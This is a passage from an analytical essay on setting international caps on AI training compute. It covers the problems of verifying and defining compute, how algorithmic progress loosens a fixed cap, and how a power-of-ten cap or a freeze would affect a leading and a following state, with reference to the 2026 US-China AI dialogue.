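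Inspection would widen this difference. Once a treaty was in force, inspectors could know how many chips a declared run used and for how long. Utilisation would then be the main unknown, and its usual range of 30% to 50% spans a factor of only 1.7. But for a past run such as OpenAI's training of GPT-4 in 2022, inspectors who arrived in 2027 would have to rely on old company records, which the other side might not accept.

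A freeze poses the same problem for every party at once, and each party would have an interest in interpreting its own record generously. The Montreal Protocol had a similar baseline, but CFCs are industrial goods for which there are production and trade statistics.

A limit written as a number also requires less information from developers. In 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", according to a post by Simon Willison. This placed the model below a publicly known threshold without disclosing how much compute Anthropic had used. If the threshold had been GPT-4's training compute, then to give the same answer Anthropic would have needed a figure that only OpenAI has.

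Some of the uncertainty is a problem for both kinds of limit. Governments choosing between 10^26 and 10^27 would want to know which existing models each cap would have forbidden. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so nobody outside Anthropic can say whether a cap of 10^26 would have allowed it. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believed were below that level but could not rule out. Ansari adds that the European, American and British arrangements have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. A rival state would be unlikely to accept that under either kind of limit.

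### What counts as training compute

Even with perfect records, parties could dispute a model's training compute because there is no agreed standard for measuring it, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. MIRI, whose own draft depends on measuring compute, concedes that the technical ambiguities need more work, and three of them could change a total substantially.

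- Post-training. Heim and Koessler could treat the later stages as about 1% of the total, but they have become harder to ignore. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI would return to larger totals once it learned how to scale up post-training. Trial runs raise a similar question. Epoch AI considers it likely that GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 if one includes the experiments that led up to it, which would reverse the order of the two models.
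- Synthetic data. OpenAI made training data for Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as well as with specialised models, some of them from other companies. By the rule of thumb above, writing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If a model of the same size had written all the data, the writing would add a third to the total. If the developer kept only one token in ten, it would add more than three times the training itself. The parties would also have to decide whether work by another company's model belongs in the sum.
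- Numerical precision. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its length. A treaty that counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one would halve the total for a run done entirely in 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's documentation mentions a medical model, MedBERT, for which not knowing the precision and chip settings could change the estimate by a factor of four.

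Lawyers and engineers can settle all of these definitions in the text of an agreement, as the Washington delegates did with "standard displacement", but no wording can recover the size of an old training run. The definitions still matter to a theory of focal points because states can use them to change the real limit without changing the number. If both governments feel that the number has to be 10^26 because it is the obvious one, a state that wanted 3 × 10^26 can get part of the way there by arguing for a narrow definition of training, and a state that wanted less can argue for a broad one. The agreement would keep the round number, but some of the bargaining over the real limit would move to the annex on counting, where states could bargain more quietly than if they reopened the headline figure.

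### How fast a cap loses its grip

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed cap looser every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after 1/log10(r) years developers under the cap can do what would have taken ten times the cap when the agreement was signed. Published estimates of r differ widely.

The most cited estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and mainly considered pre-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their result as a halving of the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a factor of 2.7 a year, which most writers round to three. Across that interval, a fixed cap could become ten times looser in as little as fifteen months or as much as four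 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a rate of about six times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) repeats that figure for modern models. The researchers checked their estimate directly by looking for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Short gaps between releases can distort this check. If two models released a month apart differ fivefold in compute, a careless extrapolation gives 5^12, or more than 200 million times a year. The researchers also had too few suitable models to test whether the rate depends on the scale of training.

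The highest rate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training and measures "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some earlier model already had. A line fitted through the most efficient models of each period gave a rate between 16 and 60 times a year. This probably overstates progress in general ability, because developers may have tuned the newer models to the tests, and because models trained to reason at length also use compute when they answer, which training compute does not include.

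| Progress per year | Source | Time for a cap to lose a factor of ten | What a 10^24 cap allows after two years, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 9 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 10 months | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | under 7 months | 3.6 × 10^27 |

If training efficiency improves by a factor of three each year, the strictest cap in the draft agreements, 10^24 FLOP, would still hold developers below GPT-4's scale after two years. The same cap would by then allow the equivalent of a run seven times the size of Grok 4's if the yearly factor is sixty. A government could accept or reject the cap depending on which estimate it believed.

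We are unlikely to know soon which row is right. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that almost all the evidence points to the compute needed for a given capability falling severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly an order of magnitude. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a treaty that restricted research on algorithms might slow the decline less than its drafters hoped.

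Algorithmic progress may not have a single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the usual estimate, a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, with a gain that could be as little as 20-fold for small models trained with 10^16 FLOP. At the slower pace, progress would take more than seven years to weaken a cap by a factor of ten. This suggests that low caps might weaken more slowly than high ones, though 10^16 FLOP is so far below any proposed cap that the extrapolation is risky. The paper also attributes 72% of the gains it measured at 2023 scales, on a logarithmic basis, to the transformer replacing an older network design called the LSTM. If progress comes in jumps like that, a cap could hold well for years and then lose most of its force between two meetings of the parties.

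The rate could also rise. Tadepalli models what happens when AI systems take over more of the research that improves AI, with the supply of chips and researchers fixed. In 49% of his simulations, progress speeds itself up indefinitely. That share is 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. He does not consider whether a shortage of training compute, which a cap is meant to create, would interrupt the process. His result is therefore a reason to doubt that the rate will stay constant, but not a forecast of progress under a treaty.

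A frontier-model limit and a freeze both fix an amount of compute, so they age as quickly as a limit set at a power of ten. The name of a model may even become misleading. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then two years after the signing, "nothing bigger than GPT-4" would permit a model as capable as one that took nine times GPT-4's compute at the time of signing. A minister who remembered what GPT-4 could do would underestimate what the limit allowed.

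### Laws go up, caps go down

Reporting thresholds also become outdated, but the pressure is mostly to raise them. As frontier training grows, more models exceed a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. An office that expected to supervise a handful of developers may ask for a higher threshold, as Erben and colleagues have already done for the EU. The drafters of a cap have reason to ask for a lower one, because they worry about what a given amount of compute can achieve.

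The domestic thresholds that make 10^25 and 10^26 familiar may therefore diverge from the limits needed in a treaty. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 while negotiators were trying to lower a treaty cap from 10^26 to 10^25, a recent official decision would support each figure, for opposite reasons.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also examines thresholds that are tied to the largest training run at the time. Such a rule could spare regulators the repeated revisions, but it would not suit a cap. No lawful run could exceed the cap, so there would be no larger run to adjust it to.

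### Steps of ten and smaller steps

Parties that wanted to hold permitted ability roughly steady would have to lower their cap as fast as methods improved. If methods improved threefold each year and the parties moved the cap only between powers of ten, they would lower it about every 25 months. Just before each revision, the cap would be nearly ten times too loose. The parties could instead start with a cap about three times too strict, which would be about three times too loose by the end. Each revision would also immediately forbid runs of up to ten times the new limit that had been legal until then. A change that large gives somebody a strong reason to block it, and in Scher and colleagues' draft either the United States or China could do so.

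Cutting the cap only in steps of ten also fits the evidence badly. A year after the signing, a panel that accepted the estimate of Ho and colleagues would think the cap had weakened by a factor of three and would probably wait. A panel that accepted even the low end of MIRI's range would think it had weakened by a factor of 16 and that a cut was overdue. People who held these two views could not compromise on a smaller cut, because the smallest one available would be tenfold.

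Half-steps look like the best compromise. In the sequence 10^26, 3 × 10^25, 10^25, the ratio between neighbours is about the same, and each step is worth roughly a year of progress at a rate of three times a year. People who count in exponents recognise 3 × 10^25 as the midpoint between the two powers of ten, and thresholds of this kind already have precedents in California and the EU. Coins and banknotes in many countries follow a similar pattern, with ones, twos and fives between the powers of ten, and people find a five as obvious as a ten. A cut from 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 would have no salience, and inspectors could hardly enforce it because the ordinary uncertainty about utilisation is several times larger than the cut.

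Half-steps between powers of ten would make a limit harder to defend. A government holding at 10^25 could no longer argue that the next stopping point is ten times higher, and at each later meeting negotiators could propose a smaller, more tempting concession.

Negotiators could avoid repeated bargaining by agreeing on a schedule. For example, the cap could start at 10^26 and fall to a third of its level every year. After two years it would be about 1.1 × 10^25. No one would mind that this isn't a round number, because it would follow from the rule, much as the Montreal percentages produced tonnages that weren't round. The parties would then need a focal point for the rate as well as the starting level. The most familiar candidate is a factor of three, but if the newer estimates are right, a cap falling at that rate would still become looser every year.

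## What each candidate gives a leader and a follower

A state may find a number easy to recognise and check but still refuse it because of what it would give the other side. Suppose the largest training run in one state, the leader, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4, and the largest run in the other state, the follower, used a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are invented, and the example assumes for simplicity that each state knows the other's figure.

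The table shows, in orders of magnitude, how far each limit would be above a state's largest training run so far. A negative figure means the state could no longer repeat that run.

| Limit | Leader's room | Follower's room |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| The follower's largest model | −1.0 | 0 |
| 10^26 FLOP | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| The leader's largest model | 0 | +1.0 |
| 10^27 FLOP | +0.3 | +1.3 |
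| Freeze, each side at its own level | 0 | 0 |

Any common cap gives the follower one order of magnitude more room than the leader. Under a cap of 10^27, the leader could double its largest run and the follower could multiply its own by twenty. Under a cap of 10^26, the follower could double its largest run, while the leader's new models could use only a fifth as much compute as its last one. If both states' largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, as frontier training has recently done, the leader would reach a cap of 10^27 in about five months and the follower in about twenty-two.

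The follower might not have enough chips to train up to the cap. Suppose export controls held it to 50,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. It could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months, but 10^27 would take nineteen months. In nine months, roughly the longest run that Epoch AI considers economic, it would reach just under 5 × 10^26. Setting the cap at 10^27 rather than at the level of the leader's current model would then benefit only the leader.

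### Models that already exist

A ban on large training runs does not remove models that developers have already trained. Scher and colleagues would let parties keep using their existing models, and the leader would probably insist on this because its companies earn money from them. The next table shows the gap between the largest models the two states could use once each had trained up to the limit.

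| Limit | Gap if old models stay in use | Gap if models above the limit must go |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 | 0 |
| The follower's largest model | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.7 | 0 |
| The leader's largest model | 0 | 0 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze, each side at its own level | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If old models stay in use, a cap below the frontier favours the leader. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the leader would keep its model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the follower could never train one as large. A cap of 10^25 would leave the same tenfold gap as a freeze, although it looks much harsher on the leader. So would a cap set at the size of the follower's best model, which sounds like a concession to the follower.

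This advantage would shrink as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a new model trained under a cap of 10^26 FLOP would match the leader's old one after about eighteen months. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, it would take about three and a half years. A lower cap would therefore keep the leader's old models ahead for longer. An agreement that also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would prolong the advantage by slowing the improvement in methods.

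The leader could also use its large model to write training data for smaller, legal ones. The follower might do the same with answers bought from the leader's companies, unless those companies refused to sell. If they had published the model itself, much of the leader's advantage would disappear.

The leader could still have to give up its old models for safety reasons. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, explains that banning training while allowing continued use of existing models suits a world where nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. If someone had, the parties would need to set a different limit. In the example, that would probably mean restricting the leader's largest model while leaving the follower's in use.

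### Who wants the higher number?

If the leader must withdraw models above the cap, it would want 10^27 and the follower would want 10^26. The lower cap forbids training runs as large as the leader's but still lets the follower grow, so the leader would immediately lose its best product and most of its lead. At 10^27, the leader would lose nothing and stay ahead for well over a year.

If old models stay in use and each government cares mainly about its position relative to the other, the preferences reverse. The leader prefers 10^26, because the follower then can't match the leader's best model until methods improve. The follower prefers 10^27, because it can then catch up, provided it can get the chips. 10^26 is equally round in both cases, but which side it helps depends on a clause about old models that delegates could easily treat as a detail to settle later.

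Governments may care about things other than relative position. Two governments that wanted economic growth above all would both prefer 10^27, and two that feared the technology would both prefer 10^26 or less, so either pair would have much less to argue about. Competition for relative position causes most of the conflict, and the experiments with unequal payments suggest that such conflict makes the parties less likely to settle on a conspicuous number.

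What the leader would accept also depends on how it would fare without an agreement. If both states' training compute grew fivefold a year without a treaty, the leader would stay ten times ahead, whereas any common cap above the follower's level would let the follower close at least part of the gap. A leader that cared only about its lead would therefore refuse most common caps. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the United States might not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very strong security around its models preserved its lead. It could then control frontier development through its own laws. A leader has reason to sign if it fears the AI it is building or doubts that its controls will hold.

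### The case for a power of ten

A power of ten does not refer to either side's product or past, and a government can present it at home as a technical standard. It also suits states that join later. Under a freeze, a third state whose largest run used 10^24 FLOP could never exceed that amount, so it would have little reason to sign. A common cap of 10^26 would let it use up to 100 times as much compute.

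A power of ten can be more or less neutral, depending on the size of each state's largest training run. In the example, 10^26 lies between the two runs and would stop only the leader from repeating its largest. If the runs are one order of magnitude apart, a power of ten will almost always fall between them. If they are 0.4 orders of magnitude apart, the chance is only 40%, assuming their position on the scale is otherwise random. In the other 60% of cases, the nearest power of ten below would require both states to cut back, and the nearest one above would let both grow.

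A power of ten is most neutral between states that are already close together. When they are far apart, some powers of ten will fall between them, and each of those will look like one side's proposal.

The two states could also use both numbers. If the leader accepted 10^27 and the follower 10^26, each could exactly double its largest run, keeping the tenfold gap. Much like the 5:5:3 ratio for navies, this would freeze the parties' relative positions, with each limit rounded up to a power of ten. Neither side would have to argue that its power of ten was the only obvious one. But the treaty would openly allow one party training runs ten times larger than the other's, and the follower's government would have to defend that in public.

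### The case for the leader's own model

A limit set at the training compute of the leader's largest model would let the leader keep everything it has already built. The follower would gain the right to catch up, which would take about seventeen months at recent rates of growth. The rule is also easy to explain to the public.

For a follower worried about relative position, this limit is slightly better than 10^27. Both would eventually let it catch up, but 10^27 would first let the leader double its largest run. The leader would prefer 10^27. The two limits differ by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the parties might well choose the rounder number, especially if they did not trust the estimate for the model. This is the most favourable case for 10^27 in the example, because both states could accept it without giving up any model and it would be the first power of ten above the leader's largest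 run.

The name would cause political trouble, because the follower would be accepting a competitor's product as the legal measure of how much compute anyone may use. The leader's company would also supply the figure. If it declared 8 × 10^26 FLOP instead of the true 5 × 10^26, it would gain 0.2 orders of magnitude of extra room. The follower would gain the same room on paper, but only the leader could use it immediately.

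### The case for a freeze

A freeze could take effect sooner than the other limits. If an accident alarmed both governments, they could tell their developers to train nothing larger than before, without first agreeing on a number or on which model is most important. Each would give up future growth but would not have to withdraw anything. A leader afraid of the technology could stop without giving the follower a chance to overtake it.

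The follower would get the worst terms of any limit in the table. It would have no room to grow or draw level with the leader, and its existing models would stay ten times smaller than the leader's. Better methods would not help it catch up, because the leader could apply them too, and to runs ten times larger. A follower might still accept if it feared the leader was about to pull much further ahead, or if the freeze were short.

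The choice of date could greatly change the gap. If the follower finished a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP the week before the freeze began, the gap would fall from tenfold to 2.5-fold. If the leader instead finished a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP that week, the gap would grow to fortyfold. Large training runs finish at irregular intervals, so moving the date by a few weeks could matter more than rounding the limit from a model's exact size.

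### Freezing first and choosing a cap later

Combining a freeze with a round cap would solve a problem that each has on its own. Suppose the two states negotiate for a year while frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The leader's largest run would rise from 5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A cap of 10^27, which would not have constrained the leader at the start, would be 0.4 orders of magnitude below its largest run. Negotiators would probably start discussing 10^28. With a freeze during the talks, both sides would still be considering the same powers of ten at the end of the year.

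The follower would need some assurance that the freeze would end, because the leader benefits for as long as it lasts and could prolong it by disagreeing about the cap. The states could set a default at the start, for example that a common cap of 10^27 takes effect after twelve months unless both agree on something else. They would still have to settle on a number at the beginning, but a default is easier to accept than a final cap because both can hope to change it.

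*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a similar sequence for loosening a compute cap. It recommends keeping the cap for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising it, probably in several steps. A fixed period is easy to verify and has good precedents in other treaties. But developers who expect the limit to rise can use that time to prepare for larger runs, and anyone who wants to influence the renewal knows when to apply pressure.

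The same paper proposes letting a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken. The figure is based on the example of a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train at the limit. Four months should give the signatories time to stay ahead of it. A cap low enough for many countries to reach would make such withdrawals more likely.

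A freeze followed by a cap would do better than a cap alone if the states expected long talks and could at least roughly check each other's current level. If they could not check, it would do worse, because disputes over the baseline might use up the time the freeze was meant to provide. If the two states were already at similar levels, a common cap from the start would be simpler.

A follower could also accept unequal terms in return for something else. Scher describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as this kind of trade, in which the nuclear powers kept their weapons and the other parties received access to nuclear energy as a kind of compensation. In a compute agreement, the leader could offer the follower chips or the right to use its largest models. Either would make the gap matter less in practice, but selling chips would also weaken the export controls that help the leader keep its lead.

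### How far apart the United States and China are

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson. If compute alone explained that lead and grew fivefold a year, the compute gap would be a factor of about 2.6, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. But the gap between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 was 2.2 orders of magnitude, because DeepSeek needed unusually little compute. The example's tenfold gap, or one order of magnitude, lies between these two values and is not an estimate of the real gap.

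A cap would have quite different effects at the two ends of that range. With the leader still at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a gap of 0.4, the follower would be at about 2 × 10^26. A cap of 10^26 would then force both states to train smaller models, and a cap of 10^27 would let both train larger ones. With a gap of 2.2, the follower would be at about 3 × 10^24. Both 10^25 and 10^26 would then fall between the two states' levels, and a dispute over which to choose would largely be about how far China may catch up.

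A gap of months between models is also weak evidence of the gap in chips. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can obtain under approved licences, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China had placed few orders for it while trying to build its own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind". This is the opinion of an official who wants America to keep its advantage. If he is right, however, China could not soon use much of the room a cap of 10^27 would give it.

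Washington is trying to keep it that way. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Four days later, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell none, though he acknowledged the drawback that China would make its own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

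### What the two governments say they want

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. He also said that the United States was leading, that China was second, and that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Because Trump describes the technology as a race with a winner, he will not readily accept a common cap that lets China catch up.

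Xi's public position is more general. On 19 November he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. A compute cap would fit that statement, but so would many other measures.

Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while America keeps its technological advantage. Of the limits in the example, a freeze fits that aim best, followed by a cap below the frontier that leaves old models in use. A Chinese government that agreed with Cui would have reason to distrust both.

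China might object to a freeze on training compute with the argument it uses against three-way nuclear talks. The same Global Times article calls those talks "neither fair nor realistic" at this stage, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, but the article is not a statement of policy on AI, and no Chinese official in these reports has applied the argument to compute. A common cap would at least be formally equal, so it would fit better with the "principles of equality, respect and mutual benefit" that the observers in the article called for.

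Neither government's stated position implies a particular power of ten. The American position favours terms that preserve a lead, and the Chinese position favours terms that look equal. A cap of 10^26 that allowed old models to stay in use might satisfy both on paper, since everyone would face the same limit and America would keep its larger models. Chinese negotiators would surely notice that American advantage, though they might care less about it if methods were improving quickly.

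### What the 2026 dialogue has covered

The first AI dialogue took place in September within the existing trade talks, led by Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The United States proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not on the agenda. If they stay off it, American negotiators will find it hard to offer chips in exchange for China's acceptance of an unequal limit.

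Trump and Xi agreed later that month to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent said before their November meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve such talks. Chan still called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

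Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely agenda items for the November AI dialogue between China and the US: a shared way of classifying and grading AI risks, rules for notifying each other of incidents, and a wider framework that would give other countries a say. The closest it came to a numerical limit was the question of how quickly a government must report an incident. Its proposed definition of serious risk was based on what happens and how a model behaves, and did not mention training compute.

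UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of what the delegations discussed that day or whether they met as planned. No published account of the earlier talks or the planned agenda mentions a limit on training compute. Officials could have raised one in private, but there is no public evidence that they did. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

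A compute figure could still enter the dialogue indirectly. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent is also interested in testing before release. If the governments agreed on such duties, they would have to decide which models the duties cover. They could borrow 10^25 from European law or 10^26 from American state law, but the figure would then be a shared threshold for reporting rather than a cap on training compute.
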